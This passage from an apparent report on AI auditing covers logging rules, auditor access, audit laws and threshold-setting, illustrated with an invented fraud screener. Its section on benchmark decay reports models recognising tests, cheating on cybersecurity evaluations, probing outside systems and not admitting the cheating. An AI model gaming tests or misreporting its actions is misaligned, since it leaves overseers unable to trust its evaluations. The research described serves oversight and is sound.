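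A random sample mostly contains claims that nobody would dispute. At the usual base rate, the screener flags about 6,700 of 100,000 claims, so the sample of 200 would include only about 13 flagged claims. The agency should draw a second sample from flagged claims alone, since those are the decisions it is most likely to have to defend.

A complete record can still be false. To check for this, testers can file some claims of their own, keep separate notes of what they submitted and when, and later compare those notes with what the investigators reconstruct from the record.

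### Published measures of auditability

Researchers have proposed several scores for the same purpose. Among other things, *Auditable Agents* measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, the share of required fields kept for each action, the share of rules an auditor can check from the record, and the share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. An agent's run counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each measure. The thresholds depend on the deployment, so two agencies could truthfully call their systems auditable while keeping very different logs.

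Solozobov scores the evidence for a decision on twelve fields. Scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 (equivalent to 5.5 to 10 fields) across four sets of recorded runs that looked alike on the surface. In a constructed example of a release check, a run that scored 0.542 failed, and one with better logging passed at 0.667. Solozobov describes the demonstration as exploratory, and it involved no new model runs.

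*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) comes closer to the drill. It reports the percentage of decisions for which the log holds the action, the alternatives and the reason for choosing the action. But this only checks that a reason is present, so a language model that always wrote down some alternatives and a plausible reason would score 100 percent. The paper's other measure of the record is

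temporal continuity = 1 − (total length of gaps in the record ÷ length of the period)

That suits a robot that makes decisions continuously. The screener would lose marks every night, when no claims come in.

These scores are all recent proposals, and none is as well established as sensitivity or a confidence interval. They measure different things, so a result on one can't be converted into a result on another. Until one is well established, a buyer will learn more from the raw counts of a drill and the definition of "fully reconstructed" used in it.

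### Article 12 and the draft European standard

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but doesn't set a score for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

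The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum leaves out the input data from searches that found no match, so it would not be enough to investigate why the system missed someone.

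Two other articles set the retention period. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the matching duty for providers. Each party has to keep only the logs it controls. If a European agency held the claims and its supplier held the model's logs, both could meet their duties and still be unable to link the two sets of records, unless their contract provided for it.

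CEN is preparing a standard, prEN 18229-1, to fill in the detail. The May 2026 draft, described in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires the provider to decide how much traceability a system needs, based on the harm it could do. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so an examiner's failure to phone a claimant could belong in the log. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical detail. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft of that standard would have logs include error messages, retries, fallbacks, times and, where privacy permits, user identities, among other things. Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). CEN's catalogue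 gives May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1.

The draft defines traceability more narrowly than a claimant might hope. Under Article 12, a system is traceable if an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from its logs to verify that it was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing how the system reached one person's result. The minimum retention period might also be too short to help that person. If the invented agency were in Europe and kept its logs for only six months, it could have deleted the March record in September, two months before the lawyer asked for it. The draft's longer period for irreversible harm might have prevented this, but only if the provider had recognised in advance that a false accusation of fraud can lead to someone losing their home.

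## What outside auditors need to see

Complete records won't help a claimant much if only the agency and its supplier can read them. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that outsiders seldom trust an organisation's audits of itself, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the organisation. Suppose the state sends an outside auditor to examine the invented claims screener. What the auditor can establish depends on what the agency and the supplier let them see.

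### Queries, internal workings and surrounding material

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access much as security researchers sort attackers. A *black-box* auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. A *white-box* auditor can also see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and train it further. *Grey-box* access lies between the two. *Outside-the-box* access covers surrounding material, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

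| Access | Accuracy | Resistance to attack | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Error rates on the auditor's own cases | Can show that an attack works, but not that none does | Nothing, unless the old version still runs |
| Internal workings | Some causes of the errors | Stronger attacks, and abilities that further training brings back | Some evidence of why, given the old version and the stored input |
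| Surrounding material | Whether test cases were in the training data, and what counted as a right answer | How hard the supplier's own testers tried | What the system did, if the logs are good |

An auditor can measure an error rate with queries alone. With 500 confirmed frauds, for example, the auditor can estimate the screener's sensitivity without knowing how it works. Queries are much weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because no finite number of them can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. If an attack on the screener failed, the auditor wouldn't know whether the filter had stopped it. This matters because an agency can switch a filter off, as Michigan's did.

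An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would change the output most, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to check whether the developer removed a harmful ability or only hid it, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a language model's safety training.

Examining a model's internals may also give evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If no classifier could identify the user's politics from the model's internal values, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of good answers. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the classifiers tested might have been too simple to find the signal.

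Auditors need the surrounding material to review past decisions, but it can't show how a model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell how a model behaves either, but it can suggest what to test. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes. The company didn't find out until 2019 that this had spread angry and misleading posts. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it earlier.

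Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, with more where the audit needs it. This is closer to Casper and colleagues' position than the two papers' titles suggest, since both groups accept that queries alone miss things. They differ mainly on how much access should be normal. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because a standard audit has to work on systems with very different internals. That seems right for measuring the screener's error rate, but I would want the auditor to have more access when checking a claim that fraudsters can't beat it.

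Cen and Alur go too far when they call black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, software made cars behave differently during tests. A supplier could likewise give the auditor a better model than the one it uses on real claims.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues agree that a leak could expose a company's trade secrets and help criminals misuse the model, but describe several ways to reduce the risk.

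The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, so that the weights never leave. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 of them from about 80 countries. Alternatively, the auditor can write tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer's servers to run on the real one. Some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

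Confidentiality contracts and legal penalties can also deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. But they aren't sure that a developer could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on its own staff.

Privacy is a separate problem because the payslips and letters belong to claimants, not the supplier. The auditor could read a random sample at the agency and take away only the counts.

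Access can also come in stages. The screener's auditor might start with queries and the logs, then ask for the filter and the instructions, and examine the weights only if some false claims got through for no apparent reason. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had. Readers need to know this because finding no problems after a week of queries is weaker evidence than finding none after a week with the weights.

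### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a supplier convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe a framework for using such proofs in audits. For the screener, a proof could work roughly like this:

1. The supplier *commits* to a model by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, so it can't switch to another model unnoticed.
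2. The auditor sends a claim, x. The supplier runs the model on it and returns the result, y.
3. The supplier's software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called C. For other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, it shows that each answer appears in a fixed table.
4. The software produces a proof that the supplier has secret weights, w, which match the fingerprint and satisfy C(x, w) = y.
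5. The auditor's computer checks the proof without seeing w.

The check can be quick because the software encodes the whole calculation as a polynomial, which the auditor's computer tests at a few points. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less agree at no more than a million points. If the computer picks a point at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities, a wrong polynomial has at most a one in a trillion chance of matching the right one there.

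With proofs for all 500 confirmed frauds, the auditor would know that the committed model flagged 450 of them. The proofs wouldn't show whether those frauds were typical, whether the findings of fraud were correct, or whether a test of resistance to attack used strong attacks. They also wouldn't show that the same model reads real claims, unless the supplier also provided proofs for some live decisions. A proof could have confirmed that MiDAS's logic trees ran as written, but the rules themselves were the bigger problem.

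Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier. They recommend full proofs for audits on demand, and review methods that need less computing for other uses. One method, Arc, is up to 10,000 times faster than approaches that commit to data by hashing it. Another, Priveri, splits the calculation among parties who must not collude, and inserts known inputs to catch cheating. It took 22.1 seconds on the language model Llama-2-7B, and Scaramuzza and colleagues consider it to need substantially less computing per token than a full proof.

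The auditor could also ask for proofs of only a random sample of decisions. Suppose the supplier secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of claims. If the auditor chose 60 claims at random after the supplier had committed to all the results, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one substitution. If the supplier cheated on only 0.1 percent of claims, the chance would be about 6 percent.

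### Who hires the auditor and who sets the pass mark

Cen and Alur distinguish *external* auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from *third-party* auditors, whom it doesn't, such as regulators and journalists. An external auditor may hesitate to fail a client who can hire someone else next year. Laws often use "third party" for both kinds.

Other fields have rules to limit this pressure. In the US, a public board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, and according to Cen and Alur, no auditor can serve for more than ten years in a row. But the audited company still chooses the auditor. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit.

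Whoever sets the criteria can influence the result just as much. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the screener's contract requires a sensitivity of at least 85 percent, and the auditor tests it on 500 frauds at the usual 5 percent error level. If the auditor presumes that the screener complies, the screener fails only if its measured sensitivity is below about 82.4 percent, so a score of 83 percent would pass. If the supplier has to prove compliance, the screener needs about 87.6 percent, so even a score of 87 percent would fail.

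### New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law, Local Law 144, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the organisations that did, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains.

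Audits under Local Law 144 measure bias by sex and race, not accuracy or resistance to attack. Their main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

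For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore reach different answers.

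They also have a reason not to publish an audit, because it could help someone bring a discrimination case for much more than the fine. A single violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits from 44 reports, all that the researchers could find up to early November 2024. Sixteen percent of the reports used "test data", which the law permits when there are too few real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result showed nothing about how the tool treated people. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that published the report.

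In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140 and their ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women and all advanced, it would be 1.21. By this method, 70 percent of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent.

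New York City's checks on the published audits were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

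The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its overall enforcement has since become more aggressive, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

### The audit duty in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

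The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Developers also write many of the criteria. The act requires each one to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the act and assesses its internal controls. A developer with a modest framework could therefore get a better report than one that promised more and fell slightly short. The invented agency also couldn't learn from the audit how accurate its screener is, even if the supplier had built it on an audited company's model.

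Developers must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but can make them read the materials on site and forbid notes. The access clause doesn't specify whether auditors can get the model's weights or run queries, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on repeating the developer's tests.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, for example to protect trade secrets. A developer that fails to arrange an audit or follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

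### Testing the auditor

An auditor's work is easier to judge when the claim being audited is specific. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that a claim of robustness should name the system, the conditions, the behaviour and the pass mark. For example, the agency could ask whether the April screener, with its filter on, clears at most 15 percent of 250 altered frauds that testers prepared under its written threat model. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 44 requirements for such audits with help from 128 practitioners, but nobody has tested whether following them improves real audits.

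A second auditor should be able to repeat the work and get a similar answer. When New York's comptroller repeated the city's review, it found at least 17 problems where the city had found one, which suggests that the city missed most of them. Readers can also check some of the arithmetic themselves. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. More than half the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate.

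Repeating an audit won't reveal faults that both auditors miss. To check for such misses, the agency could plant faults in a copy of the screener and its records and count how many the auditor finds. It might delete some log entries, mislabel some test claims and make the screener clear any claim containing a certain phrase. An auditor who can only query the screener would probably miss the phrase, so the exercise would also test whether the auditor has enough access.

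Suppose the auditor finds 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70 percent, and also reports 7 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 10 in total and the auditor has missed about 3. With only 20 planted faults, the 70 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the total could be from 8 to 14. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, which were chosen for an exercise.

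The auditor should also examine some copies without planted faults, to show how often the auditor raises false alarms. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from one New York auditor saying that tools had "passed", but no published report from it saying that a tool had failed. Perhaps every tool was good, or clients chose not to publish the failures. Giving that auditor a tool with a planted bias would at least show whether its audit can fail a biased tool.

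## How tests stop measuring what they were built to measure

A sound test can become misleading even if its questions stay the same. Suppose the agency tests its fraud screener every April on the same 500 confirmed frauds. Last year's version caught 450 of them (90 percent), and this year's catches 485 (97 percent). The agency then runs both versions on 250 frauds that investigators have confirmed since the first test, and each catches 225 (90 percent). The new version is better only on the old claims, and the gap between 97 and 90 percent is too large to be due to chance. The recent frauds are not harder, since last year's version caught 90 percent of both sets.

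### Four causes

| Cause | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test questions or answers get into the model's training data | The model does better on old questions than on new ones of the same kind, and may be able to recite the old ones |
| Tuning to the test | Developers keep whatever changes raise the score | The score rises, but results in use, or on other tests of the same ability, do not |
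| Recognising the test | The system behaves differently when it detects a test | Results change when testers add or remove a clue and leave the task alone |
| Later change | The supplier replaces the model, or the cases it meets change | The current version scores differently on the old test, or every version does worse on recent cases |

The screener's results could come from contamination or from tuning. If the model can complete an old claim from its first few lines, the claims were probably in its training data, perhaps because the supplier kept them after the first test. If it can't, the supplier may have adjusted the screener until the April score went up, but contamination is still possible because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

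### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can repair software, in August 2024, and developers widely reported their models' scores on it. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Each of the 500 problems comes from a public Python project. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, then writes a fix, which hidden automated tests accept or reject. Three engineers vetted every problem before release.

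The best scores had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes that nobody had asked for. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, 2.7 points above the best score models had already reached.

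GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one, the checks required a setting that the problem description left out. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project, Django, had added this setting in about version 4.1. Knowing Django's history helps a model work on Django, but it wouldn't help the model repair a buyer's private code.

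OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's model needed only a problem's identifier to do this. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points it added to the scores. Faulty checks also lowered scores while exposure to the answers raised them, so the two defects partly hid each other.

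### Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

In Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal, the company's engineers had written software to detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran until the test ended. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco discuss the case in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because it would have detected each repetition and produced the same low reading. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. This worked because road driving changed the conditions the software used to identify a test, while the equipment still measured the same cars' emissions.

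An AI supplier could deliberately build a model to recognise tests and behave better in them, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions, but a model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Recent models often detect signs that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour in use only if detecting those signs doesn't change how the model behaves.

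Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look less safe than it is.

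A tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a result closer to Volkswagen's. In an environment designed to tempt models into a shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from only one environment, and it may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line hints at what the benchmark measures.

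### Cheating during a test

A model can also get a misleading score by exploiting a flaw in the test, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe two ways models did this in CAISI's tests. Some searched the internet for the answers, which amounts to contamination during the test. Others fooled the automatic marking, for example by crashing a server instead of exploiting a specific vulnerability in it, as the task required.

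On one internal cybersecurity benchmark, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of runs, compared with about 0.3 percent on each of two public benchmarks. A test can therefore go out of date just because models become good enough to find loopholes that were always there.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute checked had attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and were allowed to hack only within set limits. Another language model searched the records for actions outside those limits. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder.

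These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and probably miss some. UK AISI reads the transcripts before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable substitute for reading transcripts, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so the institute thinks training methods have a large influence.

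A configuration mistake made one evaluation impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

When testers catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

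### Does every test decay?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* now usually means that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school under pressure to raise exam results may teach to the exam, and programmers judged by lines of code may write needlessly long programs.

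Gasser and colleagues argue that AI makes this problem worse. Developers compete on test scores, and those scores can feed directly into training, so a model can adapt to a test even if nobody works out how to beat it. They conclude that all metrics become less reliable under enough pressure, and that replacing each failing test with a harder one only delays the problem.

They therefore want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date, after which its tests become invalid unless someone has shown that they still work. They also want several competing measures instead of one combined score. If the agency judged the screener only by how many frauds it caught, the supplier could improve the result by flagging more people. A separate count of honest claimants flagged would reveal this. They want independent reviewers to check the measures regularly, too. Warning signs include scores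 suddenly nearing the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and scores that rise while results in use don't improve.

The claim that all metrics decay under "sufficient" pressure is hard to disprove, since one can always say that a metric that still works hasn't been under enough pressure. The mechanism also works only if developers can learn what raises the score, and if raising it is easier than improving the ability it is meant to measure.

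Random inspection can remove both conditions. Suppose the agency fully investigates a random sample of live claims each month, after the screener has processed them, and counts both missed frauds and false flags. The supplier can't know which claims the agency will choose, so it can do well only if its screener handles claims well in general. The investigators shouldn't see the screener's reasons, or the supplier could gain by making those reasons more persuasive. Fraudsters will still change their methods, but later samples will be drawn from claims that use the new methods too.

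Evidence from existing benchmarks doesn't show that decay is inevitable either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and judged 29 to be saturated because the top five models scored too close together to tell apart. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Some old tests, written by experts, could still tell the best models apart.

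The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study calculates uncertainty. It treats a 500-question test as if it had only about 22 questions, the square root of 500. At a score of 90 percent, this gives a standard error of 6.3 points instead of 1.3, which makes models harder to tell apart. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. Saturation is also different from decay, since models may have genuinely mastered the task.

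Keeping questions private made no clear difference to saturation in the study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether private tests last longer. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among private tests could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

Expiry dates are still a good idea even if some tests never decay, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will last.

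### What the remedies cost

Keeping test questions secret, as NIST's sealed-data programme does, protects against contamination, but a supplier can still tune a model to a familiar type of question. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified. The questions become less secure each time testers send them to a model on the supplier's servers, because the supplier could keep them. The agency could forbid this, or pay to run the model on machines that the supplier doesn't control.

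Fresh questions avoid that problem but are expensive to write and mark. OpenAI describes one test, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, as "resource-intensive". New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so testers have to run an older model on both sets to make scores comparable. The agency gets new examples of fraud from its own work, but only after investigators have confirmed them, and by then criminals may have changed their methods.

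If test results expired whenever the supplier updated the screener, the agency would need several full tests a year. It could instead run a short test after each update and a full one every year, with an extra full test if the screener performed worse in use. Each renewal would also give suppliers a chance to lobby for an easier test.

Comparing test results with field results is the most direct check, but it can take the most work. Examiners already review the claims the screener flags, but to find the frauds it missed, they must also review claims it cleared. At the usual base rate of 2 percent, a random sample of 1,000 cleared claims would contain about two frauds if the screener still caught 90 percent of them, and about four if it caught only 80 percent, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 11 or 21 frauds, a large enough difference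 to notice, but examiners only have time to review 5,000 flagged claims a year.

A cheaper check is to put known fraudulent claims into the ordinary queue under invented names. If the screener catches far fewer of them there than in the official test, it may be recognising the test. The agency would have to make sure it didn't pay these claims, and the check wouldn't reveal types of fraud the agency had never seen.

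### Monitoring after deployment

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six categories. The screener examples do not come from that report.

| Category | What the agency could monitor | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Frauds caught in a random sample | Correct answers may come late, cost a lot or never arrive, and gradual decline is hard to detect |
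| Operations: is the service consistent? | How often the wage search fails | Logs are scattered across different machines |
| Human factors: is it clear and useful to people? | Whether examiners open the file before accepting a flag | Too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security: can people attack or misuse it? | Hidden instructions in claimants' letters | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
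| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Whether examiners contact claimants before finding fraud | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service, and complex, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts: what are its wider effects on people? | Whether honest people stop claiming benefits | Few measures of benefit, and harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one case |

Some problems affect all six categories. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and skilled staff are hard to find. Developers, hosting companies and users each have only part of the information and often have little reason to share it. Collecting more of it can invade privacy. Rao and colleagues record what practitioners and researchers said, so their report doesn't show how common each problem is. NIST also lists unanswered questions, including how often to monitor and how monitoring relates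 to auditing.

Workshop participants wanted performance baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review. The agency could decide before deployment to investigate if the screener catches fewer than 85 percent of the known frauds in its ordinary queue. With 100 such frauds a month, a screener whose underlying catch rate was still 90 percent would fall below that threshold by chance in about 4 percent of months, or roughly once every two years. A higher threshold would detect a real decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

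Monitoring figures can become targets too. If the agency paid its supplier based on the share of flags that examiners upheld, the supplier could earn more by flagging only the most obvious frauds. Precision would rise while the screener caught less fraud, and the agency would find out only if it also checked the claims the screener had cleared.

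## Writing a measurement into a legal standard

A test result has no legal force until a law, regulation or contract attaches a rule to it. Whoever writes the rule has to choose a metric, a test method, a threshold, a tester and a consequence for failing. The table shows one set of choices the state might make for the hypothetical claims screener.

| Choice | A rule for the screener |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of honest claims that it clears |
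| Test method | One run on each claim in a random sample from the past year, with the version and settings the agency will use |
| Threshold | At least 99 percent, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval |
| Tester | An auditor whom the state appoints |
| Consequence of failing | The agency can't use that version |

If the state leaves one of these open, the supplier will most likely settle it. A law that required only "99 percent accuracy" would let the supplier pick the metric. In a year when 1 percent of claims were fraudulent, a screener that flagged no claims would comply.

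The rule in the table has a similar weakness, since a screener that flags nobody clears every honest claim. The state therefore also needs a rule on the share of frauds caught. It should set the two rules together, because a supplier can usually satisfy either one alone by changing how readily the screener flags claims.

The consequence of failing a test affects how much care the other choices need. A rough test may be enough if failing it leads only to a published warning, but if failing takes a product off the market, the supplier's lawyers will examine every detail of the method.

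### Fixed, relative and declared thresholds, and rules about process

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, like the limit for a contaminant in drinking water. Everyone can see it in advance, and a supplier can't negotiate it down. It works best for a narrow use in which errors do roughly the same harm everywhere. A single figure for detecting benefit fraud, marking exams and recognising faces would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

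A relative threshold compares the system with whatever it would replace. The state could require the screener to flag no more honest claims than the simple wage-comparison rule does. On the earlier invented figures, the screener would fail because it flags 5 percent of honest claims and the wage rule flags 4 percent. A relative threshold allows for difficult claims, since both systems face the same ones. But it can let a bad system pass if the baseline is worse. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that MiDAS reached alone, so a replacement with 80 percent of its findings reversed would have counted as an improvement.

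The baseline can also fall over time. If each new version only has to score within half a point of the previous one, ten updates could lower the score by 5 points without any version failing. It is safer to compare every new version with the first approved version.

Under a declared-performance standard, the seller chooses a figure and must legally meet it. Sellers know their own systems, and competition may lead them to declare higher figures. But a seller could honestly declare a poor figure without breaking any rule. Buyers can compare declared figures only if every seller uses the same test method. For example, the screener's precision was 94.7 percent on a test set that was half fraud, but 15.4 percent in the field.

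Rules about process alone require steps such as testing, recording and review, but no particular result. Governments can adopt them before anyone agrees on a measurement, and can use them to cover harms that nobody knows how to measure. But a supplier can follow every step and still sell a bad system.

### Who bears the risk of a small test

The screener as first described clears 95 percent of honest claims, so it would fail a 99 percent rule easily. Suppose the supplier makes it slower to raise flags, and it then clears 99.2 percent of the honest claims in a test. For a share p of n claims, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is

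lower bound = p − 1.645 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the rule uses only one end of the interval. If the test has 2,000 honest claims, the bound is 98.87 percent and the screener fails. With 10,000 and the same score, the bound is 99.05 percent and the screener passes.

The state could instead have based the rule on the score itself or on the upper end of the interval. The next table compares these options for two invented screeners, each tested on 2,000 honest claims. One truly clears 99.2 percent of honest claims, so it should pass. The other truly clears 98.5 percent, so it wrongly flags 50 percent more people than the rule allows.

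| What has to reach 99 percent | Most wrong flags allowed | Chance that the 99.2 percent screener passes | Chance that the 98.5 percent screener passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 13 | 27 percent | Under 1 percent |
| Score itself | 20 | 87 percent | 3 percent |
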